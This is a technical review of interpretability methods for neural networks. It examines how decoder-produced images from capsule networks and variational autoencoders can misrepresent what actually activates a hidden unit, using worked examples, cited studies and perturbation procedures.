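# Reconstruction networks as explanations of hidden units: when decoded images misrepresent what activates a unit

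## Capsules, decoders and the images they produce

In *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules*, Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2018) trained a network to classify small greyscale images of clothing. A decoder, which is a second network that turns internal activity back into images, produced a clear picture of a sneaker for the unit that represents sneakers. However, a search that started from random pixels found another image that partly activated the same unit but was unrecognisable as a shoe.

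The second network is a decoder, or reconstruction network. Decoded images are popular with people studying what a unit inside a network responds to, because anyone can read them. But a decoder is trained to produce images that resemble the input, and such an image may not show what made the unit respond.

An image enters a neural network as a grid of numbers, one per pixel if it is greyscale. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by learned weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is. The numbers between the input and the output are called hidden because the training data do not state what they should be. A unit is any part of the network whose activity someone wants to explain, whether one neuron, a group of neurons or one entry in a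 longer vector. The encoder is the part of the network that turns the image into internal activity, and the decoder turns that activity back into an image.

### The capsule network of 2017

In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), Sabour, Frosst and Hinton built a network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. A capsule is a group of neurons whose outputs form one vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a particular thing is in the image, and its direction represents that thing's properties, such as position, size or slant.

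The first convolutional layer slides 256 filters, each 9 by 9 pixels, across the image and records how strongly each one matches at each position, producing 256 maps of 20 by 20 numbers. A second convolution moves two positions at a time and reduces the maps to a 6 by 6 grid. At each of the 36 grid positions, the network groups the results into 32 vectors of eight numbers, and these 1,152 vectors are the primary capsules. The final layer has ten digit capsules, one for each digit from 0 to 9, each a vector of 16 numbers.

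Every capsule's raw vector $s_j$ goes through a "squashing" function, which produces the output $v_j$:

$$v_j = \frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}$$

The first fraction sets the output's length, which is the capsule's activation, and the second keeps the raw vector's direction. Raw lengths of 1/3, 1 and 3 become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The output length stays below 1 however long the raw vector is.

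A procedure called routing by agreement connects the primary capsules to the digit capsules. Each primary capsule multiplies its eight numbers by a separate learned matrix for each digit, which gives a prediction of what each of the ten digit capsules should contain. A digit capsule's raw vector is a weighted sum of the predictions made for it. At the start, each primary capsule divides its weight equally among the ten digits. The network then takes the scalar product of each prediction with the resulting digit vector, moves weight towards the digits where that product is large, and computes the digit vectors again. Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds, and the network recalculates the weights for every image. They intended capsules for strokes and loops that predict the same position and slant for a 6 to jointly activate the capsule for 6, so that each image would produce its own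 tree of parts and wholes.

For classification the network learns from a margin loss, computed separately for each digit $k$:

$$L_k = T_k \max(0,\,0.9-\|v_k\|)^2 + 0.5\,(1-T_k)\max(0,\,\|v_k\|-0.1)^2$$

Here $T_k$ is 1 if digit $k$ is in the image and 0 otherwise. A digit that is present adds no loss once its capsule is at least 0.9 long, and an absent digit adds none once its capsule is at most 0.1 long. The factor 0.5 halves the loss from absent digits, which would otherwise shrink all ten capsules early in training. The formula depends only on the capsules' lengths, so it does not train the network to store a digit's slant or stroke thickness in the direction of the vector.

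### The decoder and why it is there

Sabour and colleagues added the decoder to supply that reward. It has three fully connected layers, in which every number in one layer feeds every number in the next, with 512, 1,024 and finally 784 units, one for each pixel of the image. During training a mask sets nine of the ten digit capsules to zero and leaves only the capsule of the correct digit. The decoder therefore works from 16 informative numbers and 144 zeros. Its loss is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels it produces, $\hat{x}_p$, and the pixels of the input, $x_p$, and the complete training objective is

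$$L = \sum_k L_k + 0.0005 \sum_p (x_p-\hat{x}_p)^2$$

The small factor keeps the pixel error from outweighing the classification term. If all 784 pixels had the largest possible error, the second term would be about 0.39. A capsule of length zero for the correct digit adds 0.81 to the classification term.

The decoder was meant to provide regularisation, an extra requirement during training that discourages a network from fitting chance features of its training set. On MNIST with three rounds of routing, adding the decoder reduced the test error from 0.35% to 0.25%, averaged over three training runs, or about ten fewer errors per ten thousand images. With a single round, the error fell from 0.34% to 0.29%.

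The decoder's benefit depends on the rest of the network. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) found that a masked decoder did not improve a simplified capsule network without routing on MNIST. Accuracy was 99.29% with the decoder and 99.39% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. In a network with routing, the decoder raised accuracy on images of two overlapping digits from about 90.2% to 93.3%.

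The decoder's use for explanation was a by-product. After training it, Sabour and colleagues noticed that they could change one number in a capsule's vector, decode again and see what that number represented. They also decoded images that the network had misclassified. For a 5 misread as a 3, the decoder drew a 5 when they left only the capsule for 5 on, and a 3 when they left only the capsule for 3 on. They took the two pictures as an explanation of how the network had confused the digits.

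*Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks* (2020) objects that the 2017 analysis explored the reconstruction network rather than the capsules. The objection seems partly right, because a decoded image depends on both networks and the image alone does not show what each contributed. Some recent work separates regularisation from explanation. In *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules*, Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026) keep a decoder in their fruit-recognition network purely as a regulariser and use Grad-CAM to explain the network's decisions. Grad-CAM follows the gradient of a class score back into the network and marks the regions of the input image that drove the score.

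### Decoders trained with the encoder and decoders added later

In the 2017 design, the encoder and decoder train together. Gradients from the pixel error flow back through the decoder to the 16 numbers, then to the matrices and filters that produced them, so the encoder also changes to make the input easier to redraw. With a post-hoc decoder, researchers instead finish training the encoder and freeze its weights, then train the decoder on the encoder's activity, so the pixel error changes only the decoder.

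In *REM*, Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) pruned weights from capsule networks so that routing would settle into fewer distinct patterns, and measured the variety of patterns as an entropy. On MNIST, pruning cut the entropy from about 9.5 to 4.2 in networks trained without a decoder, but barely lowered it in networks trained jointly with one. They suggest that a jointly trained decoder makes the capsules encode a richer description of the input. When they then fitted a decoder to a frozen, pruned network, the decoded digits still varied in orderly ways as they changed the capsule's values. So the capsules had encoded much of the information about a digit's shape without being trained with a decoder, although the evidence is a panel of example images with no score.

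How a jointly trained decoder is connected to the network also affects the representation. Gu and colleagues trained convolutional networks together with decoders and measured how a controlled change in the input, such as sliding the digit up or down, spreads over the numbers in the representation. A higher score means that fewer numbers carry the change. For vertical shifts, the score was 0.0009 with a plain decoder, 0.0032 with masking, where the decoder receives only the correct class's group of units, and 0.3192 with both masking and the squashing function. The full capsule network, which includes routing, scored 0.0464. The readable dimensions that made capsules attractive to look at seem to owe more to masking and squashing than to routing.

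An image from a jointly trained decoder therefore describes a network that the decoder helped to shape. This is not a problem if that network is the one in use, but the result may not hold for the same architecture trained without a decoder. A post-hoc decoder does not change the network. It is also the only option when the encoder is someone else's trained vision model or a human visual cortex recorded in a scanner.

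### Where capsule networks stand

Capsule networks did not become a mainstream architecture, and in 2026 they are mostly confined to small datasets. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, put the best capsule result on ImageNet, a standard benchmark for image classification, at 60.07%, when the best transformers and convolutional networks were at about 90%. They also tested 121 capsule architectures for the tree of parts and wholes that capsules were supposed to learn, and did not find it. Routing in the middle layers barely changed from image to image. Many capsules in those layers died during training, that is, stopped responding to any input. In one five-layer model, 63% of the capsules in the fourth layer died. Their gradient analysis shows that dead capsules stay dead because the update to a capsule's weights shrinks in proportion to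 its activity, and the update to its activity shrinks with those weights.

Other studies have also found weaknesses in capsule networks. *Learning with Capsules* (2022), a survey, identifies their vector-valued activity and routing as the reasons they are inefficient and hard to train. On shifted, rotated and stretched digits, Gu and colleagues got 94% accuracy from a plain convolutional network and 79% from the capsule network, although robustness to such changes had been one of the main advantages claimed for capsule networks. *Towards the characterization of representations learned via capsule-based network architectures* examined several capsule designs on four image collections and concluded that their representations may be less disentangled, and less closely tied to part-whole relationships, than the literature commonly states.

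Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2024), in *Masked Capsule Autoencoders*, raised a capsule network's accuracy on ten ImageNet classes from 73.1% to 82.1% by first training it to fill in missing patches of images. The original 2017 design needs too much memory to train on those images. *A taxonomy of interpretation and explanation methods for capsule network architectures*, a review by Tawalbeh and Oramas Mogrovejo (2026), finds that researchers have studied the inner workings of capsule networks but have done relatively little to justify individual predictions.

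The 2017 network is still convenient for studying decoded images because its decoder turns 16 numbers into 784 pixels and its whole training objective fits on one line.

### Variational autoencoders

The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, is much more widely used than capsule networks. Its decoder is half of the model rather than an addition to a classifier. The encoder turns an image into a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ for each dimension $i$ of a latent vector. The model draws a random value from each of those distributions, and the decoder rebuilds the image from these values. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2)$, which pulls every dimension towards a standard bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. This makes it possible to generate new images by decoding random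 values drawn from that curve. If a dimension does not improve the reconstruction enough to offset its penalty, it collapses to the bell curve for every input and carries no information about the image. The unit to explain is usually one latent dimension. Unlike a capsule, it has no length that signals presence, and zero is the middle of its range. Asking what activates it therefore means asking which images push its value far up or far down.

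### Three questions about a unit

An image offered as an explanation of a unit could show what information the unit's activity carries (how much of the input can be recovered from the activity alone), what makes the unit active, or what the network uses the activity for. Captions seldom make clear which. A decoder is trained to recover the input, so its images bear most directly on what information the activity carries. To find out what activates a unit, researchers have to run images through the encoder, including some unlike the training set, and measure the unit's response. To find out what the network uses the activity for, they have to change or delete the activity and see what happens to the output.

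A smoke alarm shows how much the information a signal carries can differ from what would trigger it and what it is used for. Suppose only burning food has ever set off the alarm in a particular house. Its sound then carries the information that something is burning in the kitchen. Shower steam would also set it off, though this has never happened, and the household uses the alarm to decide whether to get out. Now suppose a painter learns to paint the scene from the sound alone, trained only on that house's history. The painter produces a smoking pan every time and has always been right, but no number of these paintings would show that steam can also set off the alarm.

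In the capsule network, a decoded digit can show a property that a capsule encodes but the final classification doesn't use. After the last round of routing, the predicted digit depends only on the lengths of the ten capsule vectors. Slant and stroke thickness are encoded in a vector's direction, which the decoder can use, but changing the direction at that point without changing the length would leave the classification the same.

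A decoder learns to minimise the distance between its output and the input, whatever the capsule represents. Peer and colleagues therefore conclude from their sneaker example that the decoder's images cannot explain why a capsule is active. The example does not show how much information about a sneaker the capsule's sixteen numbers contain when the input is a photograph of one.

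## What a decoder's training lets its images show

Many images can produce nearly the same activity in a unit, and a decoder has to return one image for all of them. When researchers train it on squared pixel error, the image that minimizes this error is the average of those images.

To derive this, fix an activity vector $z$ and let $m(z) = E[x \mid z]$ be the pixel-by-pixel average of the training images that produce it. If the decoder returns $f(z)$, its expected error on those images splits into two parts:

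$$E\big[\|x-f(z)\|^2 \mid z\big] = E\big[\|x-m(z)\|^2 \mid z\big] + \|m(z)-f(z)\|^2$$

The cross term is zero because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. The first part is the spread of the images around their average, which no decoder can reduce. The second part is zero only if $f(z)=m(z)$. Suppose a pixel is white (1) in three of the ten images that share an activity and black (0) in the other seven. Drawing the pixel black gives a mean squared error of 0.30, drawing it white gives 0.70, and drawing it dark grey (0.3) gives the minimum of 0.21.

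Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, call this average the expected pre-image. They use the blur in a decoded image to measure how much the features ignore, because the picture is blurred where images with the same features differ. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) likewise attributes over-smoothed pictures to averaging. Decoders trained to produce realistic images, including diffusion decoders, return one sharp, likely image instead, so blur no longer shows the reader what the features ignore.

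The result also holds for the 2017 capsule network, even though its training loss multiplies the pixel error by only 0.0005. The classification loss does not depend on the decoder's weights, so the small factor does not change the decoder's best output. In a variational autoencoder trained on squared error, the encoder samples each latent vector at random, so many images can produce the same vector. The decoder outputs the average of those images, weighted by how likely each one was to produce it.

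In practice the average is approximate. Almost no two training images produce exactly the same 16 numbers in a capsule, so a decoder with unlimited capacity could memorise one picture for each vector. A real decoder's output varies smoothly with its input, so it averages over images with similar activity. For activity unlike anything in training, the derivation doesn't determine the output, and the decoder extrapolates.

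### What accompanies the activity

The average includes every pixel, whether or not the unit depends on it. If the cows in a training set usually stand on grass, a unit that responds to cows will decode to a cow on a green background, even if the colour of the background has no effect on the unit.

Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this clearly with hand-designed image features, such as the histogram of oriented gradients, which records the directions of edges in small cells of the image. They computed the features from greyscale images, so the features contained no colour, and trained decoders to reconstruct the colour originals. The decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, but they left some areas grey, including people, and occasionally produced the wrong colour. All the colour came from the generator prior, which is what a decoder has learned about how images usually look.

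The same decoders also recovered overall brightness, which the edge features are supposed to discard. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that the decoders inferred it from the pattern of edges and the content of the scene. The decoders were not using a leftover trace of absolute brightness, because multiplying the input's brightness by 10 or 0.1 hardly changed the decoded image. A viewer can't tell from the decoded image which details the features contained and which the decoder inferred.

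They also tested single units in AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, by switching on one unit in the final layer and setting the rest to zero. Each unit in that layer stands for a class. The image decoded from the "apple" unit looked more like the average of all apple images than like a typical apple, and the images for some other classes were hard to interpret. The decoder also had to extrapolate somewhat, because real photographs never leave 999 of the 1,000 final units at zero.

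Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured an apple green or blue and could recover the new colour by decoding the whole final layer. Most of the information came from the small values of classes the network had not predicted, since setting the five largest values to zero harmed the decoded image less than keeping only those five. A good image decoded from a whole layer is therefore weak evidence about the layer's most active unit.

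### A unit with two pixels

Two pixels are enough to show how far a decoded image can depart from what drives a unit. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the brightness of two pixels, measured from their averages so that zero is mid-grey. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, as might be the case for neighbours in a photograph. The unit computes a weighted sum $u$ of the two. The best linear decoder draws pixel $i$ as

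$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,u)}{\mathrm{Var}(u)}\,u$$

If the pixels follow a joint Gaussian distribution, this is exactly $E[x_i \mid u]$, and a decoder with more layers could not improve on it.

The unit $u = x_1$ has variance 1, and its covariances with the two pixels are 1 and 0.8, so at $u=1$ the decoded image is (1, 0.8). The unit does not depend on the second pixel, yet that pixel is almost as bright as the first in the decoded image.

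For $u = x_1 - 0.8x_2$, the covariance with the first pixel is $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$, and with the second it is $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$. The variance is also 0.36, so the decoded image is (1, 0). The second pixel does not appear in the image, although brightening it by 1 lowers the unit by 0.8. The unit is the first pixel minus the part that the second predicts, and that remainder is uncorrelated with the second pixel.

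A smaller negative weight gives the wrong sign. The unit $u = x_1 - 0.5x_2$ has a variance of 0.45 and a covariance of 0.6 with $x_1$. Its covariance with $x_2$ is 0.3, which is positive even though the weight on $x_2$ is negative.

| Unit | Effect on the unit of brightening $x_2$ by 1 | Decoded image at $u=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | none | (1, 0.8) |
| $x_1-0.8x_2$ | falls by 0.8 | (1, 0) |
| $x_1-0.5x_2$ | falls by 0.5 | (1.33, 0.67) |

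In the last row, the decoder draws the second pixel bright, although brightness there suppresses the unit. Each decoder is the best possible for its unit, and more training data from the same source would not change the pictures. Data with a different correlation would change them. If the correlation were −0.8, for example, the same unit $x_1$ would decode to (1, −0.8).

### Filters and patterns

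Neuroscientists faced the same problem when interpreting linear classifiers of brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes filters from patterns. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurement channels, while a pattern shows how strongly that signal appears in each channel.

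The simplest example has two channels. The first records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the filter is (1, −1). The filter gives the second channel as much weight as the first, but the second channel contains no brain signal, so its value in the pattern is zero.

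In another example, the classes differ only in the first channel, and noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first, because the second channel helps cancel the noise. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place.

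The conversion from a filter $w$ to a pattern $a$ is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top x)}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. As Haufe and colleagues point out, fitting the channels to the extracted signal by least squares gives the same $a$. That fit is a linear decoder trained on squared error, so the decoded image of a linear unit is its pattern, and the unit's weights are its filter. The two agree in general only when the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the pixels of natural images are not.

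Haufe and colleagues recommend interpreting the pattern, and researchers still follow this advice. For example, *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* converts its classifiers' weights into patterns before relating them to the brain. This suits a neuroscientist, who wants to know where in the brain a signal appears and uses the classifier only to find it. For a hidden unit, the choice depends on the question. Someone explaining a unit is often asking about the weighted sum itself, in which case they should interpret the filter, because the pattern can mislead. The pattern is still the right one to use when asking what the unit's activity indicates about the image.

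### The effect of masking in capsule networks

The mask used to train the 2017 capsule network narrows the average further, although Sabour and colleagues do not draw this conclusion themselves. Because of the mask, the decoder receives a non-zero vector from the capsule for 7 only when the input is a 7. For capsule $k$ its best output is

$$f_k(v) = E[x \mid v_k = v,\ \text{class} = k]$$

which is an average over images of class $k$ alone. If the capsule for 7 also responds to some 1s, or to a scratch on the page, those images never enter the average. The network in effect has ten decoders, one for each digit, which share most of their weights, and nothing in training teaches the decoder for 7 to draw anything except a 7.

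This would explain the clean sneaker in the clothing experiment. Peer and colleagues concluded that their network used the sneaker capsule as a "none of the above" class, active for arbitrary inputs, and that the reconstruction network hid this. A masked decoder would hide this behavior even if such inputs were common in the training set, as long as they had other labels.

The decoder does not have to draw a 7 for every possible vector in the capsule for 7, as Sabour and colleagues' work with overlapping digits shows. They laid one digit over another in a 36 by 36 image, with the boxes around them overlapping by 80% on average, and decoded one capsule at a time. The decoder separated the digits well, even where they shared pixels. In two examples they also decoded a digit that was neither in the image nor predicted by the network. The capsule for 7 did not yield a 7 when the image held a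 5 and a 0, nor did the capsule for 0 yield a 0 when it held an 8 and a 1, although an 8 contains loops that could pass for a 0. They infer that the network does not simply fit every digit to the image as well as it can, since routing has already assigned the strokes to the digits that are there.

The result rules out a crude version of the masking argument, in which the decoder would draw a 7 whatever the capsule contained. It is less relevant to the version above, because the margin loss pushes the capsule of an absent digit below a length of 0.1. A vector that short is close to the all-zero input, for which the decoder always produces the same image. A capsule that is strongly active on an image of another class is more informative. The misread 5 in the first experiments was such a case, and the decoder drew a 3 from the capsule for 3, but this is only one image, and it is ambiguous.

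When digits overlap, the training target also leaves out part of the input. The experimenters have the original image of each digit, so they train the decoder to return only the chosen one. The target is a clean 5 even if strokes from a 0 help activate the capsule for 5.

A researcher could remove the masking effect by freezing the network and training a separate decoder for capsule $k$ on every image, whatever its class. The average would then include images of 1s that activate the capsule for 7, but it would still exclude inputs outside the training set.

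One could still argue for accepting the clean sneaker. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) proposes that activity represents whatever one can recover from it, regardless of what caused it. In one of its examples, a person sees a rope and reports a snake. Under this definition, the activity in the visual cortex represents a snake. The definition also makes sense of illusions and dreams, where the content has no matching external cause. A decoder that draws the snake is then correct about what the activity represents, but its image doesn't show that a rope set off the activity.

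### Details that leave the activity unchanged

The theory of inverse problems, which deals with recovering an object from incomplete measurements, sets a limit on every decoder. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) describes this limit for medical scanners. The null space of a linear scanner contains everything that produces a measurement of zero. Adding something from the null space to the object does not change the measurement, so the addition is "invisible" to the scanner.

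Some changes to an image don't affect a unit's activity, so a decoder can't recover them from that activity. For the unit $u = x_1$, these are changes to the second pixel alone. For $u = x_1 - 0.8x_2$, they are changes in the direction (0.8, 1), which raise both pixels by amounts that cancel out. A capsule reduces 784 pixels to 16 numbers, so around any image there are at least 768 independent directions in which a very small change leaves the capsule's vector the same, to a first approximation. If a decoder draws a detail that lies in one of these directions, it is relying on patterns in its training set. The detail may be very accurate, as with the blue skies, but its accuracy depends on how closely the new image resembles the training set.

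Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, quantify the unavoidable error. They take all the realistic images compatible with a measurement, which they call the feasible set, and find the largest distance between any two of them. Any single image a decoder returns must be at least half that distance from one of those two images. In the two-pixel example, the images (1, 0.2) and (1, 1.4) both give $u = x_1 = 1$. They are 1.2 apart, and the decoded image (1, 0.8) is 0.6 from each.

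They also prove that some false details are inevitable. If a decoder always returns realistic images that agree with the measurement to within the noise, and returns nearly the same image each time for a given measurement, then for some true images it will add a realistic detail that is not there. Such details can be as large as half the width of the feasible set. This theorem may not apply to a decoder that returns an average, because the average of several realistic images is often too blurred to be realistic, but the half-distance limit still applies.

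The severity of the limit depends on which images count as possible. Iagaru and colleagues shrank MNIST digits to 12 by 12 pixels and trained networks to restore them, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, the restored images were almost perfect, and the researchers found no hallucinations among the first 100 test images. No two images in the collection shrink to exactly the same small image, so in principle each small image identifies its original. When the researchers added noise, the networks hallucinated, and did so more often at the higher noise level.

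A decoder for hidden units can be accurate on its own dataset and still mislead about what activates a unit. Among photographs of clothing, the images that give a capsule a certain vector may all look alike. But very different images, such as the odd pixel patterns that a gradient search can find, can produce the same vector, and the decoder's error on the clothing photographs doesn't show whether they do.

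Iagaru and colleagues also describe a check that requires no decoder. They search a dataset for all images compatible with a measurement, pick the two that differ most and have a person look at both. The same search would work for a hidden unit, using images that activate it nearly equally. This method can only underestimate the ambiguity, because a larger dataset might contain a pair that differs more. A small dataset may contain no match.

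### Reconstruction from networks with random weights

Experiments with untrained networks show that a reconstruction can be clear even when the network has learned nothing, so a clear reconstruction does not by itself show that a network has learned to represent what is in the picture.

In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) replaced the trained weights of VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, with random numbers. They recorded the activity that a photograph produced in one layer, then adjusted a white-noise image by gradient steps until it produced the same activity. The random network yielded better images than the trained one. In one deep layer, its result within 100 steps was better than the trained network's after 2,000. From the trained network's last pooling layer, they could rarely recover even the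 outlines of objects.

For each layer of the main random network in this study, the researchers sampled several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed one picture of a monkey, so the network was not purely random. However, on the example image where they compared all three networks, a network with purely random weights also had a lower reconstruction error than the trained network. The method used no trained decoder and no rule favouring natural-looking images, so a generator prior cannot explain the quality of the reconstructions.

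The follow-up is more relevant here because it used trained decoders. In *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2017) froze a VGG-16 network with either random or trained weights and trained a new decoder for each layer on ImageNet. The decoders for the random network learned faster and ended with lower errors. Error rose steeply with depth for the trained network and only slowly for the random one, so the gap between them grew. In AlexNet, the difference was very small at the one layer where they compared the two on new images. They concluded that training for classification discards details that do not help tell classes apart.

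The size of the layers explains much of this. The colour images in the 2017 experiments contain about 155,000 numbers. The first block of VGG-16 turns them into 3.3 million, and even the fifth has about 115,000. That many random weighted sums are likely to preserve most of an image. A capsule has only sixteen numbers, so a faithful image of a particular handwritten digit is better evidence that the capsule has encoded its shape. But part of that image doesn't depend on the sixteen values, because the position of the non-zero numbers already identifies the digit.

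More recent work shows that training does affect reconstruction. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) trained decoders for a range of large vision encoders and compared the results on a standard set of photographs. Encoders with higher input resolution gave better reconstructions, as did those trained on purely visual objectives. Such comparisons can show which encoder keeps more detail, but showing that an encoder learned to keep it would require comparing it with the same architecture before training.

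*Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind but, unlike the earlier studies, reports that reconstruction failed completely with random weights. This counts against those studies only if the random encoder had a decoder trained specifically for it, as in the 2017 experiments, because an untrained decoder usually gives poor images whatever the encoder preserves. The paper's trained system had learned only from radio signals, yet it produced recognisable reconstructions of photographs. The paper takes this as evidence that the encoder learned physical structure common to both kinds of data. The result also means that an encoder can support recognisable reconstructions of photographs without having been trained on any.

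Heavily corrupted activity can also yield good images. Onoo and colleagues added noise to the activity in trained networks and then searched for images that matched it. They measured the change as one minus the correlation with the original activity, so 0 means unchanged and 1 means unrelated. In the lower layers of VGG-19, they could change the activity by 0.7 and still recover images within 0.1 of the original on the same scale. Dosovitskiy and Brox had found something similar in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, where setting every active unit to the same value hardly affected the decoded image. The exact activity of any one unit in such a layer can therefore have very little effect on the image.

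### When the encoder and decoder train together

The strongest reply to these arguments is that a jointly trained decoder has helped to shape the unit whose images it produces. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured how much this can matter by training AlexNet's weights together with the decoder's. Reconstruction error for higher layers fell sharply, and images decoded from the fifth convolutional layer became almost perfect. But random activity decoded to much less natural-looking images than with the original AlexNet, which suggests that the jointly trained decoder depended more on the activity and less on its generator prior.

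In the two-pixel example, joint training can remove the mismatch. If a linear encoder and decoder are trained together only to reconstruct both pixels from one unit, they settle on the direction in which the pixels vary most, which here is $x_1 + x_2$. At $u=1$, that unit decodes to (0.5, 0.5). The unit weights the two pixels equally and the decoded image shows them as equally bright, so the image accurately shows what drives the unit.

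A capsule also has to classify, so the reply holds only in part. The pixel error can shape the direction of a capsule's vector, so the direction plausibly does encode the slant and stroke thickness that the decoder draws. But the classification loss mainly determines the capsule's activation. When a training image belongs to another class, the mask hides the capsule from the decoder, so only the classification loss directly corrects the capsule for responding to that image. Neither loss applies to inputs outside the training set, such as the unrecognisable image that partly activated the sneaker capsule.

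## Making the images: decoding a capsule and changing one dimension at a time

The decoder of a trained capsule network turns a capsule's vector into an image. Researchers can decode the vector unchanged, or change one number in it and see how the image changes. They have used both methods to explain single predictions and to name what a capsule has learned.

### Decoding the capsules after a mistake

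To examine a single prediction, a researcher follows these steps:

1. Feed the image to the encoder and compute the length of each digit capsule.
2. Set every capsule except the longest to zero and decode. This gives the reconstruction for the digit that the network predicted.
3. If the prediction is wrong, return to the original vectors, keep only the capsule of the correct digit and decode again.
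4. Put both pictures beside the input and look for strokes that each one has kept, moved or left out.

Sabour and colleagues did this with the 5 that their network misclassified as a 3, and with overlapping digits, where the network misclassified an 8 as a 7 in one image and a 9 as a 0 in another.

Shahroudnejad, Mohammadi and Plataniotis (2018), in *Improved Explainability of Capsule Networks*, applied the method to every mistake their network made on 1,000 MNIST test digits. Each of their digit capsules had only two numbers. The correct digit had the second-longest capsule in all but one of the mistakes, and the third-longest in that one. They decoded the predicted capsule, the second-longest and the correct one. Each input resembled both the predicted and the correct reconstruction, which they took to explain the error. They also suggested showing users the second- and third-longest capsules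 as alternative answers.

There is a reasonable case for reading the pictures this way, because the network decides by comparing the lengths of the same vectors that the decoder turns into pictures. The label "3" alone gives no clue to what went wrong. A decoded 3 that follows the slant and proportions of the input suggests that the capsule for 3 has encoded details of this image, and a viewer can see which strokes fit a 3 and which fit a 5.

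But the resemblance might come from the input alone. A scrawl halfway between a 5 and a 3 will resemble good drawings of both digits, however the network processes it. Decoding the runner-up capsules of correctly classified digits would help test this. If those images resemble their inputs just as closely, the resemblance doesn't explain why the network misclassified the other digits.

The decoder is also receiving inputs unlike those it was trained on. Because of the mask, it never received the capsule for 3 from an image labelled 5 during training. It received the capsule for 5 from those images, but by the end of training the network classified nearly every training digit correctly, so that capsule was almost always the longest, with a length usually close to 0.9 or above. On a misread 5 it may be much shorter.

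Vranay, Ruzmetov and Sinčák (2024) make a stronger claim for decoded images in *Interpretability Using Reconstruction of Capsule Networks*. They write that "improved reconstruction quality directly enhances interpretability", because clearer pictures let a viewer infer how the network processes its input. They trained a capsule network with three types of decoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The pictures improved with the choice of decoder, with mean squared error falling from 0.038 to 0.033, but classification accuracy barely changed, staying between 71.4% and 71.7%.

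A fourth model had the lowest error, 0.027, but its decoder also received information from the encoder's intermediate layers through lateral connections. Vranay and colleagues acknowledge that these connections can obscure what each layer contributes. They also added background capsules, which exist mainly to help reconstruction, and the pictures improved again. In both cases, some of the extra detail can reach the picture without passing through the class capsule, so we may learn less about that capsule from a better picture.

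### Changing one dimension

Dimension perturbation starts from the same vector:

1. Encode an image and keep the vector of the correct or predicted capsule.
2. Choose one dimension and change it by a series of amounts, leaving the other numbers alone.
3. Decode each changed vector and set the pictures in a row.
4. Repeat for other dimensions and other images, and name what changes along each row.

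Sabour and colleagues varied each of the 16 dimensions from −0.25 to 0.25 in steps of 0.05, which gives 11 pictures per dimension and 176 per digit. They labelled six example rows "scale and thickness", "stroke thickness", "localized skew", "width and translation" and, twice, "localized part". Two of these labels name a pair of properties, so some dimensions visibly changed more than one property. One dimension almost always controlled the digit's width. Others affected a single part, such as the loop of a 6 or its ascender, the stroke that rises above the loop.

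Bondarenko, AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas, in *Analyzing the Explanation and Interpretation Potential of Matrix Capsule Networks*, repeated the procedure on matrix capsules, a later design. A matrix capsule stores an object's properties in a 4 by 4 matrix and its own activation in a separate number. The researchers changed each matrix entry by up to 0.3 in either direction. One entry altered the curve at the top of a 7, another altered the length of the bottom curve of a 5, and a third altered how far the top of a 4 was open. The inventors of matrix capsules had called this matrix the pose, meaning the object's position relative to the viewer. Bondarenko and colleagues point out that the changes do not necessarily correspond to physical pose, and that what the entries encode seems to depend heavily on the dataset.

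### How far to move a dimension

Papers differ by a factor of more than 60 in how far they move a dimension. *DeepCaps* (Rajasegaran, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2019) moved one by at most 0.075 in a deeper capsule network. *PointCaps* (2021), which applies capsules to three-dimensional point clouds, moved one between −5 and 5, which compressed a lamp along one axis.

| Work | Data | Range |
|---|---|---|
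| Rajasegaran and colleagues | Handwritten digits | −0.075 to 0.075 |
| Sabour and colleagues | Handwritten digits | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| Bondarenko and colleagues | Handwritten digits | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| *PointCaps* | Point clouds of lamps | −5 to 5 |

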